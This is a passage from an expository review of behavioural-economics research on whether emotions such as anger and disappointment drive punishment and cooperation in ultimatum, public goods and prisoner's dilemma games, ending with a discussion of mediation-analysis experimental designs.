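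In the remaining experiment, 73 people played the Justice Game in the laboratory. In this game, punishing is free. If the proposer keeps $9 and offers $1, there are four possible responses: the responder can accept, cut the proposer's payoff to $1 as well, raise her own payoff to $9, or swap the two payoffs. She reports her feelings and then sees only two of these options, chosen at random. In some pairs, such as accepting or cutting the proposer's payoff, she gets the same money either way.

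Valence errors predicted the harsher choice in these pairs, but no better than reward errors did. The researchers also tracked people's mouse movements across the grid. After about 1.65 seconds, the paths of those who later swapped the payoffs differed from the paths of those who later raised their own payoff. For one pair of options, this happened after about half a second. People didn't yet know which options they would get, so they can't have been adjusting their reported feelings to fit a choice they had already made between those two. But they could already have decided to be harsh or lenient, and felt accordingly.

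Social preferences could still explain the result, because holding the responder's money constant doesn't hold the proposer's constant. Fehr and Schmidt's formula fits it poorly, since anyone with an alpha above zero, meaning anyone who dislikes having less than the other player, should always close the gap when doing so is free. A preference for returning unkindness fits better, because it predicts harsher choices after worse offers.

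### Mostly disappointment

If feelings drive punishment, anger is the obvious candidate. Heffner and FeldmanHall tested this in 2022 with 1,491 participants in three games. Before playing, each person placed 20 emotion words on the grid. The researchers trained a neural network on these placements, then used it to guess which emotion each unlabelled click during the games stood for. This avoided asking participants whether they felt angry, which might have suggested the answer.

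| Game | Most likely emotions when punishing or defecting | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game (715 people) | sadness 13.5%, disappointment 12.8%, disgust 12.5% | 10.3% (5th) |
| Prisoner's dilemma (306) | disappointment 8.8%, sadness 8.7%, disgust 7.4% | 5.1% (9th) |
| Public goods game (470) | sadness 10.4%, disappointment 9.6%, sluggishness 8.4% | 4.7% (8th) |

Anger ranked first only when the proposer offered 5 cents out of a dollar, and even then it was nearly tied with sadness. The prominence of disappointment fits the idea that people react to a gap between what they expected and what they got, but it fits less well with the usual link between retaliation and anger.

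The map is rough. When tested on words people had placed themselves, the network identified the right word 36% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. The researchers acknowledge that two dimensions can't separate anger from disgust, because both are unpleasant and arousing. When they used each person's own placement of the words instead of the group's, disappointment was no more likely than anger in the ultimatum game.

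The results for defection are a bigger problem for emotion-based accounts. In both cooperation games, people most often reported feelings close to neutral on both scales before defecting. These were more than five times as common as strongly unpleasant, highly arousing feelings. A person who gives little after seeing others give little, without feeling much about it, may just be matching the others' behaviour.

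### Where later experiments disagree

*The Preserved Role of Emotion Prediction Errors Across Adulthood* is a preprint on an online ultimatum game with 272 people aged 25 to 85. It again found that valence errors predicted punishment better than reward errors did, at every age. Older people forecast their own feelings less accurately, which the researchers had not expected.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking in *Distinct neural computations scale the violation of expected reward and emotion*. They scanned the brains of 43 people in China during the same task. All three errors predicted rejection, but the effect of reward errors was about two and a half times that of valence errors (−3.93 against −1.54). Patterns of brain activity linked to reward errors distinguished rejections from acceptances with 72% accuracy, while patterns linked to emotion errors did no better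 than chance. With so few people, the scans may just have been too noisy to show a difference for emotion errors.

Nobody has explained the reversal. The stakes may matter, since the participants in China could expect up to 50 yuan from an offer, while those in the 2021 ultimatum games could expect at most 50 cents. The setting may matter too, since surprise in feeling predicted punishment better than surprise in money in the online experiments, but not in the scanner or in the laboratory Justice Game.

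In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people learned how their partners behaved. Emotion errors were associated with choices when people knew little about a partner. Reward errors mostly tracked one brain signal, the feedback-related negativity, while emotion errors more consistently tracked another, the P3b, which predicted people's next choices. Heffner and colleagues call the two signals only partially distinguishable.

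That claim is narrower than the one from 2021, and it makes sense on either account of cooperation. A player can rely on a familiar partner's record, but with a stranger she may go by how the encounter feels, either because the feeling motivates her or because it sums up impressions that a single payment doesn't capture.

Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues, in *Emotion and prediction errors*, a 2025 commentary on the scalp recordings, ask what an emotion error actually measures. Money received is a fact about the world, and it doesn't depend on what anyone expected. A reported feeling may already include the surprise. To see why this matters, let *o* be the offer and *e* the offer she expected, and suppose her feelings depend on both the money and the surprise:

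feeling = *a* · *o* + *b* · (*o* − *e*)

If she forecasts her feelings correctly for the offer she expects, the forecast is *a* · *e*, because she expects no surprise. Subtracting it gives

valence error = (*a* + *b*) · (*o* − *e*)

If the valence error is the reward error multiplied by a constant, it can't add anything to a regression that already includes the reward error. Anything it adds in real data must come from something else, such as a mistaken forecast, a mood, or a feature of the offer other than the amount of money.

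There is good evidence that reported feelings include surprise. In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), people chose repeatedly between pictures that paid different amounts. How pleasant they felt depended on the money, on how it compared with what they expected, and on what the other picture would have paid.

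The calculation above also suggests testing emotion errors by putting the reported feeling into the same model as the error. Vollberg and colleagues point out that when the 2025 researchers did this, only the reported feeling predicted choices. For money, both the amount and the error did. *Affective Prediction Errors in Persistence and Escalation of Aggression* (2024), a set of five experiments with 4,607 people that held reward errors constant, likewise found that emotion errors didn't always improve predictions beyond the feeling itself. So feelings may well influence choices without surprise about feelings having a separate effect.

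### Feelings as a measure of utility

Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall present their 2021 findings as a challenge to models of decision-making that focus only on reward. By reward they mean money, so the challenge is to the selfish version of rational choice. *Hidden Reward* (2024) proposes that reported feelings can help reveal subjective value, meaning what an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. If so, a utility model would predict the 2021 findings.

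Two responders with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences might both expect $4.50 and be offered $2 out of $10. Accepting would leave each of them $6 behind the proposer. A responder with an alpha of 0.2 values accepting at 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8, so she accepts. A responder with an alpha of 0.6 values it at 2 − 0.6 × 6 = −1.6, so she rejects. Their reward errors are identical and can't predict who will reject. If reported pleasantness follows utility, the second responder reports feeling worse, and her more negative valence error predicts that she will reject. Yet both are choosing the option they prefer, and no feeling has to cause either choice.

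The 2021 regression gave each participant her own sensitivity to money, which would account for much of a stable difference like this one, but not for reasons for disliking an offer that change from round to round. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall's model also easily outperformed a utility model, but the utility model allowed only for extra money mattering less as the amount grows. Economists who believe in social preferences wouldn't defend that model, because it left out the proposer's payoff and made a responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting whenever she got exactly what she expected.

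The utility reading has trouble explaining one recent finding. Teoh, Reisman and Heffner reported in 2026 that how pleasant people felt predicted their beliefs about future outcomes, beyond what the rewards themselves predicted. Utility is supposed to measure how much someone likes an outcome, and liking a payment less is no reason to expect a smaller one next time, so a plain measure of value wouldn't shift beliefs. The feeling might still carry information that the payment left out, such as how friendly a partner seems.

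### What design could tell the readings apart

Adding more predictors to the regression won't show whether feeling causes rejection or is only a good measure of utility, because it would predict rejection in either case. To find out, the experimenter has to change the feeling itself.

The experimenter could first estimate each responder's alpha from a series of choices between divisions of money. Responders would then see a chart of past offers, so that they all expect about $4.50, and each would receive the same $2 offer. Before answering, half would play Tetris, which reduced anger in the experiments on third-party punishment, and half would look at a blank screen. Both groups would wait three minutes, so extra time to think couldn't explain a difference between them.

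If feelings only measure utility, playing Tetris should improve reported feelings but leave rejections at about the rate the estimated alphas imply. If feelings cause rejections, Tetris should reduce both reported bad feelings and rejections.

The experiment should include a separate group that never rates its feelings. In Xiao and Houser's data, responders who could send an angry note rejected fewer offers, and marking an unpleasant feeling on a grid may give some of the same relief. Rating also changes how people forecast. *Trial-by-trial learning signatures in self-reported affect that require introspection* (2025) reports that emotion errors shrank with practice only when people had been reporting their feelings, and that the shrinking did not affect their choices.

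To test whether surprise about feelings matters in its own right, the experimenter would have to change the forecast of feelings instead. Some responders could read that most people feel calm about the offers in this game, and others that most people feel upset. Both groups would see the same chart of past offers. The same $2 offer would then produce a larger emotion error in those who expected to feel calm. If they felt as bad as the others but rejected the offer no more often, the feeling itself would be the better predictor and the forecast could be dropped from the model.

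## Cooperation after induced moods and under time pressure

Experimenters can also keep the payoffs, rules and other players the same but change the player's state, for example by showing her a frightening film beforehand or giving her only ten seconds to decide. On a rational choice account with fixed preferences, her choice should not change.

### How a mood could change a choice

That prediction assumes the film doesn't affect her beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player whose alpha and beta are both 0.6 cooperates only if she thinks her partner is at least 80% likely to cooperate. Some psychologists think that good moods make people optimistic about unrelated matters and bad moods make them pessimistic. If the film lowers her estimate from 85% to 75%, she switches from cooperating to defecting. The film has changed her belief about a stranger, but not her preferences.

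A mood could also change a player's attitude to risk, since cooperating is a gamble on what the partner will do. In experiments on decisions that involve nobody else, fear made people avoid risks and anger made them more willing to take them. A frightened player might defect because defecting is safer.

Mood may also affect decisions by shifting attention. A responder with an alpha of 0.3 who is offered $2 out of $10 would end up $6 behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.2 to her, and she accepts. If a bad mood makes her dwell on the gap and weigh it a fifth more heavily, accepting is worth 2 − 0.36 × 6 = −0.16, and she rejects. This is harder to reconcile with fixed preferences, because alpha measures the weight she puts on the gap. Only people who were nearly undecided would change their minds, so we should expect small effects.

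### Surfing, tightropes and flowers

Nguyen and Noussair (2022), in *Incidental Emotions and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, showed films to 141 students at the University of Arizona through virtual reality headsets. Everyone in a group watched the same film for five or six minutes. The film meant to induce fear put the viewer on a tightrope across a canyon. The happy film was about surfing in the tropics, the disgusting one was about revolting things found in food, and the neutral one showed a field of flowers.

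Participants then played ten periods of a public goods game in groups of three or four. Each player had 20 tokens per period, and each token put into the common project paid every group member half a token. Nguyen and Noussair expected happiness to raise contributions, partly because Drouvelis and Grosskopf had found that happy people contributed more than angry ones. Instead, participants in all three emotion conditions contributed less than those in the neutral condition.

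| Film | Average contribution | Players who gave more when others had | Players who gave a steady amount regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12.7 tokens | 51% | 34% |
| Happiness | 10.0 tokens | 58% | 17% |
| Fear | 9.7 tokens | 74% | 3% |
| Disgust | 10.3 tokens | 66% | 6% |

The films made no detectable difference in the first period. Contributions then fell in the three emotional groups but not significantly in the neutral one, and by the last period each emotional group was giving significantly less than the neutral group.

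These results are fragile. Nguyen and Noussair didn't correct for running several tests, and correcting for just the three last-period comparisons with the neutral group would leave only fear significant. Simple comparisons of the averages over all ten periods found no significant differences. A regression did find significant differences, but it estimated them at 3.9 to 6.3 tokens, while the averages differ by only 2.4 to 3.0, and the reason for this discrepancy is unclear. The regression also didn't account for group members influencing one another, and only nine groups saw each film.

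The neutral group is the unusual one, because contributions normally decline in public goods games played without a film. The flowers may have kept cooperation up while the other films had no effect. Nguyen and Noussair favour a similar explanation, suggesting that the neutral film suppressed the feelings that usually arise during the game and lead people to respond to low contributions with low contributions. This would support an emotion-based account of the decline, but they call the idea speculative, and a group that watched no film would have helped to test it.

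Chance could also explain much of the difference between the groups. Nobody in the neutral groups was a consistent free rider, while one or two people were under each of the other films, and even one free rider can bring down a whole group's contributions. Players' beliefs about each other may matter too, since they knew that the rest of their group had just watched the same film.

### Guilt, joy, fear and anger

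Other researchers have induced emotions with writing or staged events. In *Exploring the impact of positive and negative emotions on cooperative behaviour* (Kjell and Thompson, 2013), 95 students in London spent about ten minutes writing about either something that made them feel guilty, something that gave them joy, or their normal routine. They then played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for lottery tickets. They thought their partner was a person on another campus, and the experimenter pretended to phone a colleague there so that both sides could start together, but the partner was a program that played tit-for-tat.

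The writing had no significant effect on how often participants cooperated (*p* = 0.69). Their social value orientation, meaning whether they preferred equal or selfish divisions of points in a separate questionnaire, did have a significant effect. By contrast, Ketelaar and Au found that guilt made uncooperative players cooperate more, but only in the first 10 of the 40 rounds after the writing.

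Kjell and Thompson offer several explanations. Ketelaar and Au's players had already played 40 rounds before they wrote anything, whereas the London students were new to the game and may have been trying out moves at random. People also tend to discount a feeling once they realise that its cause has nothing to do with the task. The partner's strategy may also have hidden an effect, because a selfish player who recognises tit-for-tat has good reason to cooperate even without feeling guilty. With about 32 students in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

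Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, compared fear with anger. To induce fear, they told some of their 175 participants in Germany to expect a simulated job interview and introduced them to two detached interviewers in lab coats. To induce anger, they unfairly criticised essays that other participants had written. A control group expected only to read a text aloud. While they waited, the participants played games they thought belonged to another study.

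The researchers reduced twelve measures from these games to two scores. The cooperation score covered trust, gifts, contributions to a public good and similar choices, and the punishment score covered fines and rejected offers. Frightened participants had higher cooperation scores than angry ones, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. So the experiment can't show whether fear raised cooperation, anger lowered it, or both.

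The difference came entirely from people with a selfish social value orientation, which the researchers measured two weeks later. Selfish participants who were frightened cooperated about as much as prosocial ones and scored roughly a standard deviation higher than selfish participants who were angry. The researchers think frightened people cooperate out of self-interest, to gain the protection of others, but the comparison includes only 16 frightened and 17 angry people. Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the result, because it held when the researchers controlled for participants' choices between lotteries.

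Anger had no significant effect on the punishment score, which combined rejections in the ultimatum and impunity games with second-party and third-party fines. This is consistent with the five null results for incidental anger in third-party punishment, but not with the smaller experiments in which people punished more after writing about something infuriating.

### Bad moods and low offers

The most consistent effects of incidental emotion come from the ultimatum game. Experimenters in China showed 228 people a photograph of a face for three seconds before each of 54 offers. The participants had to remember whether the face was a man's or a woman's. In one experiment, they rejected 48% of unfair offers after neutral faces, 51% after sad ones and 52% after disgusted ones. In another, they rejected 48% after neutral faces, 51% after fearful ones and 53% after angry ones. In a third, happy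 and surprised faces made no difference.

All four increases were significant, and their similarity suggests that unpleasantness in general caused them. If only anger increased rejections, a sad face shouldn't have done so. The attention explanation fits well, because it predicts that any bad mood will lead a few undecided responders to reject.

But an increase of three to five percentage points is far smaller than the nearly 60 points that Gummerum and colleagues' model implied for furious adults. The participants in China also rated the emotions on the faces, not their own, so they may not have felt any of them. Some may have half-consciously taken the face for the proposer's, though they were told it wasn't.

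### How large are the effects?

A small effect would produce results this scattered in small samples. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025) starts from the inconsistency between studies. It is a multilevel meta-analysis, meaning that it allows for several results coming from the same study. Prosocial behaviour is broader than cooperation, since it includes acts such as giving to charity.

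*The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior* (Fan and Cheng, 2026) combines 70 results from 41 studies, with 10,173 participants, and finds that sadder people were slightly more prosocial. The correlation was 0.13, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.18. The effect varied with the participants' age group, but not with their sex or the method used to make them sad.

In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.13 corresponds to a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The virtual reality experiment had about 35 people per film. If other moods have effects of similar size, most experiments this small will miss them, and those that detect an effect will overestimate its size.

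Fan and Cheng also checked their data with a p-curve, which tests whether the significant results include more very small *p*-values than values just under 0.05, as they should if the effect is real. They conclude that the effect is real and that publication bias doesn't explain it. The p-curve supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it ignores results that weren't significant and so can't show how many of those went unpublished. The true average effect may therefore be below 0.13.

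Sadness seems to make people a little more generous, but it also made responders in China reject more unfair offers. If sadness simply made people more selfish, they would have given less and rejected fewer unfair offers. Pessimism about other people doesn't explain the rejections either, since a responder has already seen the offer.

### Ten seconds to decide

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more to a public good when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. They proposed that cooperation is most people's intuitive response and that reflection makes them more selfish.

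Intuition is different from emotion, though many writers group them together. Someone who cooperates out of habit, because it usually benefits them in everyday life, can do so quickly and feel nothing. Even a clear effect of time pressure would therefore be evidence against careful calculation, but not for anger, guilt or sympathy.

Hurrying people can also raise contributions by confusing them. A selfish player's best choice is to give nothing, so any mistake she makes looks like cooperation.

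In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. On average, people under time pressure gave almost exactly as much as people who had to wait, but about two thirds of those under time pressure had answered too late. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time rules, as the original analysis had done, the people under time pressure gave about ten percentage points more.

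That gap can appear even if time pressure affects nobody. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, while the rest decide more slowly and give 45%, so that the average is 50%. Random assignment puts the same mix in both groups. Almost everyone can wait when told to, so the waiting group still averages 50%. But excluding the slow people from the time-pressure group leaves only those who give 60%. The comparison that keeps everyone avoids this bias, and it does not support the idea that time pressure makes people cooperate.

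In 2016 Rand concluded from a meta-analysis that deliberation often lowers cooperation. But when Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 studies in 2020, the link between intuition and cooperation came from six studies that manipulated people's use of emotion, according to Nguyen and Noussair. Time pressure and distracting mental tasks don't seem to have a systematic effect on cooperation.

### What a fast answer means

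Some of the evidence for intuitive cooperation came from comparing how quickly cooperators and defectors answered when they could take as long as they liked. Faster answers from cooperators might suggest that cooperation is intuitive, but in 2015 Ian Krajbich, Ernst Fehr and colleagues objected that people also answer faster when they strongly prefer one option, and more slowly when two options seem almost equally good.

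The prisoner's dilemma shows how misleading this can be. Suppose two players each expect their partner to cooperate. One is selfish, with a beta of 0, and the other dislikes being ahead, with a beta of 0.5. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points, and a player who is exploited gets 2. The table shows each player's choice, and by how many points she prefers it, when exploiting the partner earns 7 points and when it earns 5.5.

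| Payoff for exploiting the partner | Selfish player | Player who dislikes being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | defects, by 2 | cooperates, by 0.5 |
| 5.5 | defects, by 0.5 | cooperates, by 1.25 |

When exploiting pays 7, the selfish player has the easier decision and should answer faster, so defection looks intuitive. When it pays 5.5, the cooperator should answer faster, so cooperation looks intuitive, even though neither player has changed her preferences or the way she thinks. An experimenter who ran only one of these games could therefore draw either conclusion, depending on which payoff she used.

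Forcing people to hurry avoids this problem only if the analysis includes those who miss the deadline, because excluding them again selects people by their natural speed.

### Heart or brain

Telling people how to decide is the manipulation that does change behaviour. In *Signaling Emotion and Reason in Cooperation*, Levine, Barasch and colleagues (2018) found that people who relied on emotion in a prisoner's dilemma were more likely to cooperate than those who relied on reason. In *Affect and prosocial behavior*, Gärtner, Andersson and colleagues (2022) tried similar instructions on a much larger scale, in a survey of 1,828 Swedish adults with real money at stake. They told a third of the participants to rely on their hearts and not their brains, told another third to do the reverse, and gave the rest no such instruction.

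Everyone faced the same choices, in random order. The second column of the table shows average behavior across all three groups.

| Choice | Average behaviour | More prosocial with heart than with brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 66% cooperated | yes |
| Public goods game | 58% contributed | no significant difference |
| Trust game, first player | 64% trusted | yes |
| Trust game, second player | 74% repaid trust | yes |
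| Dictator game | gave 38% of the money | yes |
| Gifts to charity | gave 53% of the money | yes |

On a combined measure of all six choices, the heart group was 0.32 standard deviations more prosocial than the brain group. Most of this difference came from the instruction to reason. Compared with people who got no instruction, the brain group was 0.21 standard deviations less prosocial, while the heart group was 0.11 more prosocial, a difference just short of significance (*p* = 0.053). People who described themselves as generally intuitive were no more prosocial than those who said they were generally deliberate.

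The instructions did change how people said they decided. The heart group reported relying more on emotion than the brain group, and did slightly worse on a question about jellybeans that tests whether people follow the odds or a misleading first impression. But Gärtner and colleagues acknowledge that people may take an instruction to follow their emotions as an instruction to be kind.

The first experiment by Levine and colleagues gives good reason to worry that instructions to use the heart or the brain suggest which choice to make. They asked 364 people to guess what a player in a prisoner's dilemma had done. When told that the player had decided "based on emotion", 61% guessed that the player had cooperated, compared with 23% when told that the player had decided "based on reason". If most people think that emotional players cooperate and rational ones don't, telling someone to use her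 heart is close to telling her to cooperate. Telling her to use her brain might sound like a request to earn as much as possible.

The Swedish result still has some value, because people gave up real money, and an experimenter's hint would have to be fairly persuasive to make them do that. But the result can't show that sympathy or any other feeling caused the extra generosity, because someone who felt nothing could also have followed the hint.

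### Anger at somebody who has defected

Players in a one-shot public goods game must decide before they know what anyone else has done, with or without time pressure. The Swedish participants also learned nothing about the outcomes until the end. Participants in both kinds of experiment had no defector to be angry with, so we can learn little from either about why people retaliate.

Mood experiments make participants angry at someone other than the person they can punish. The angry participants in Germany were angry at whoever had criticised their essay, and this did not measurably increase their punishment of strangers. Like the result for onlookers who recalled an old grievance, this is compatible with an emotion-based account, because a player who has just been cheated can punish the person who angered her and has no reason to discount her anger as irrelevant to the game.

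Positive results are more useful. If an angry face or a memory makes responders reject more offers, this is some evidence that a feeling can change a choice without giving the player new information. But it doesn't show how strongly anger at a real defector would affect that choice.

According to the meta-analysis *Does gratitude enhance prosociality?*, gratitude had larger effects when experimenters produced it on the spot, for example in an economic game, than when participants recalled an occasion for it. Its effects were also larger when it was a response to someone's kindness than when it was a general appreciation of life. Anger may well work the same way. But a player who receives help in a game has a reason to return it even if she feels no gratitude, so the larger effect could include some unemotional reciprocity. The same problem arises with anger at a defector, because a player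 can have a reason to retaliate without being angry.

An experimenter could make better use of the heart and brain instructions by giving them to players who have just met a defector and can pay to punish him. If "use your heart" works as a hint to be kind, players given that instruction should punish less than players told to use their brains. If it gives their feelings more influence, the angry ones should punish more.

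## Experiments that isolate one causal path

Measuring how much anger contributes to a player's retaliation requires splitting the effect of a partner's defection into the part that passes through anger and the part that doesn't. Statisticians call this mediation analysis. They have worked out which experimental designs allow it and what assumptions each design requires. Those assumptions are especially hard to meet when the mediator, the variable the effect passes through, is a feeling.

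### Total, direct and indirect effects

A responder in the ultimatum game gets either a fair offer or a low one. *M*(fair) and *M*(low) are how angry she would be after each. *Y*(offer, anger) is 1 if she would reject that offer at that level of anger, and 0 if she would accept it. Statisticians call these quantities potential outcomes because only some of them happen. The effect of the low offer on her choice divides as follows.

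total effect = *Y*(low, *M*(low)) − *Y*(fair, *M*(fair))

indirect effect = *Y*(low, *M*(low)) − *Y*(low, *M*(fair))

direct effect = *Y*(low, *M*(fair)) − *Y*(fair, *M*(fair))

The indirect effect is the difference between a responder's choice when facing a low offer with the anger it causes and her choice when facing the same offer with only as much anger as a fair offer would have caused. The direct effect is the difference in her choice when the offer changes from fair to low but her anger stays at the fair-offer level. The two effects add up to the total effect.

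If a responder rejects $2 only because she is angry, the low offer has an indirect effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0. These values are reversed for a responder whose dislike of inequality would make her reject $2 even when calm. Both accept $5 and reject $2, so an experimenter who sees only their choices can't tell them apart.

The difficult quantity is *Y*(low, *M*(fair)), what she would do if she received a low offer but felt as angry as a fair one would have made her. Nobody is in that situation without outside interference. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, call such quantities "cross-world" because they combine two states that can't both occur. They point out that no data carry information about these quantities, so every estimate of an indirect effect rests partly on assumptions that no study can check.

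A low offer can affect rejection by several routes:

- offer → rejection, if she simply doesn't think the sum worth having
- offer → judgement of unfairness → rejection
- offer → anger → rejection, if the small sum annoys her whether or not it is unfair
- offer → judgement of unfairness → anger → rejection

The indirect effect through anger covers both routes that contain anger, whereas a path-specific effect covers whichever routes the researcher chooses. It is the change in rejection when the offer switches from fair to low along the chosen routes and stays fair along all the others. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a job-search workshop that may raise people's confidence. Greater confidence may help them find work, and finding work may make them less depressed.

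"Path-specific effect" is a standard term in statistics, but "path-specific experiment" doesn't seem to be the established name of any design. It is best read as describing experiments that switch on, block or measure one causal route. Researchers usually refer to such experiments by their specific design.

### What measuring anger can and can't show

The usual approach is to randomise the offer, ask responders how angry they are, and check whether the offer still predicts rejection after accounting for anger. Randomisation guarantees that the offer caused any difference in anger between groups given different offers, but it doesn't guarantee that anger caused the rejections, because responders' own characters also affect how angry they get. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) write in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* that measuring a mediator, such as anger, "breaks" the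 experimental design by bringing in data that nobody randomised.

Suppose half of responders are strict about fairness and half are easy-going. When offered $2, strict responders have an 80% chance of getting angry and, independently, an 80% chance of rejecting the offer. For easy-going responders, both chances are 20%, also independently. Four fifths of the angry responders are then strict, so angry responders reject 68% of the time and calm ones 32%, even though anger has no effect on anyone's decision.

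A researcher could try to fix this by measuring strictness before the game, but the judgement that the offer is unfair can't be measured in advance, because the offer causes it. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, a 2025 paper, explains that when one mediator influences a later one and also affects the outcome, researchers can't recover the natural indirect effect through the later one without further assumptions, even if they have measured both. Anger is the later mediator if judging an offer unfair both makes people angry and gives them an unemotional reason to reject it.

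In a pilot study reported in *Coupling and Decoupling of Unfairness and Anger in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Srivastava, Espinoza and Fedorikhin (2009) gave 141 students an offer of $2 or $4 out of $10, supposedly from another student. The students rejected 57% of the $2 offers and 19% of the $4 offers, and they found the $2 offers less fair and more infuriating. The size of the offer no longer predicted rejection significantly once the analysis included either anger or perceived unfairness, so each variable, taken separately, seemed to explain the whole effect.

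When anger and perceived unfairness were both in the analysis, anger was the stronger predictor of rejection and unfairness was only marginally significant. But in a comparison of four causal models, one with a direct route from unfairness to rejection fitted much better than one in which unfairness worked only through anger. Pillutla and Murnighan had found anger the better explanation, while Srivastava and colleagues conclude that both matter. It's unclear from the pilot how much each matters, because people rated the offer's fairness and their own anger after they had accepted or rejected it.

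A stricter version of this check compares equally angry responders who received different offers. If the offer affected rejection only through anger, and nothing else influenced both anger and rejection, these responders would reject at the same rate. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) develops a test of this kind. If the rates clearly differ, at least one of the two conditions is false. Finding no difference is less informative, particularly in a sample as small as the pilot's, where a moderate direct effect of the offer could easily go undetected.

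Measurements can also make emotions seem less important than they are. Matarazzo, Pizzini and Greco (2020), in *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, rigged a card game so that 300 students who started with 10, 19 or 40 tokens all finished with 19. The students then divided the tokens with a supposed partner. The game changed the students' emotions, but those changes barely mediated its effect on their offers, and the researchers conclude that emotions matter less in these decisions than the literature assumes. They may be right, but the tokens were worth nothing. The average effect could also be near zero if an emotion made some people more generous and others less.

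Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, worked out the range of indirect effects that remain possible when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables. Without such assumptions, that range always includes zero after an experiment that randomises only the treatment, so the data alone can't show whether the anger caused by low offers raises or lowers rejections, however many responders take part.

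### Two positive links and a negative path

One remedy is to run two experiments, the first showing that low offers make people angry and the second showing that people made angry directly reject more offers. Psychologists call this a causal chain. Its conclusion can be wrong even though both experiments are randomised, as a hypothetical population shows.

Suppose anger and willingness to reject are both scored in points. In 40% of people, a low offer raises anger by 1 point, but that anger lowers their willingness to reject by 1 point, perhaps because they notice their anger and take care not to act on it. The other 60% expected a low offer and don't get angry at it, but when something else angers them, they become 1 point more willing to reject.

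| | Effect of low offer on anger | Effect of anger on willingness to reject | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained people (40%) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| People who expected it (60%) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Low offers make people angrier on average, and anger makes people more willing to reject on average. Multiplying these two average effects gives an indirect effect of +0.08, but the true average indirect effect is −0.4, because the people who get angry at low offers are the ones whom anger makes less willing to reject them.

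If half of people get angry at low offers but never act on anger, and the other half act on anger but don't get angry at low offers, each link averages +0.5. The product is +0.25, even though nobody rejects a low offer out of anger. This example is contrived, but a milder pattern would also cause trouble. Multiplying the average links gives the correct average effect only if the sizes of the two links are uncorrelated across people.

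Some statisticians avoid the cross-world problem by estimating a different effect, one that requires weaker assumptions. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes interventional effects, in which each person receives a level of the mediator drawn at random from the levels among people who got a low offer, or among those who got a fair one. In the invented population, the interventional effect is +0.08, because a random draw breaks the connection between who gets angry and how anger affects them. This effect correctly predicts what would happen if anger were assigned at random, but it doesn't explain why these people accepted or rejected their offers.

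### Setting the anger as well as the offer

Imai and colleagues propose designs in which the researcher manipulates the mediator as well as the treatment. These designs make different assumptions, and this section includes a causal chain for comparison.

| Design | What the researcher does | What the researcher has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | randomises the offer in one half of the sample, and both offer and anger in the other half | induced anger works like anger that arises by itself; for each person, anger has the same effect whatever the offer |
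| Crossover | gives each person one offer and records her anger, then gives her the other offer with the same anger | induced anger works like anger that arises by itself; the first round doesn't influence the second |
| Parallel encouragement | as in the parallel design, but only nudges people's anger up or down | the nudge affects choices only through anger, and makes nobody's anger move the wrong way |
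| Causal chain | estimates each link in a separate experiment | the two links don't vary together from person to person |

The parallel design would give the correct answer for the invented population. Suppose that a low offer also directly raises everyone's willingness to reject by 1 point. In the half where only the offer is randomised, the total effect would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In the other half, where the researcher sets the anger, the low offer would raise willingness to reject by 1.0. Subtracting 1.0 from 0.6 gives −0.4, the true indirect effect.

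The subtraction works only because anger in that population has the same effect after a fair offer as after a low one, which is not true of real responders. When Gummerum and colleagues had people write about an infuriating event, anger raised rejections of unequal offers but not of equal ones. Imai and colleagues find a similar obstacle in a 2006 experiment by Daria Knoch and others, who used magnetic pulses to disrupt part of the prefrontal cortex while people responded to ultimatum offers. The manipulation was unusually well controlled, since everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether the pulses were real. But disrupting the region affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones.

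Even when the assumption holds on average, the parallel design can give the wrong indirect effect. Imai and colleagues construct a population like this, in which the design returns 0 when the true value is 1.

The crossover design doesn't need that assumption. To estimate the indirect effect of a low offer, the researcher would give a responder a fair offer, record how angry she was, and then give her a low offer while keeping her anger at that level. But after seeing a fair offer she may expect another, and the formal theory of anger implies that she will find a low one more frustrating than if it had come first. Imai and colleagues mention this kind of reference point as a reason the design can fail. Waiting between rounds may help. In a survey experiment on immigration that they discuss, researchers waited about two weeks and found little carry-over.

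Encouragement designs suit emotions better because they only nudge a person's feelings, and no experimenter can set anger to an exact level. The nudge can be writing about an infuriating event, playing Tetris or following an instruction to stay neutral. The experiment that told onlookers to intensify or restrain their feelings about an unfair dictator used only half of such a design, because it varied emotion but not unfairness. Every onlooker faced the same unfair division, so the experiment could not measure the effect of unfairness or how much of it passed through emotion.

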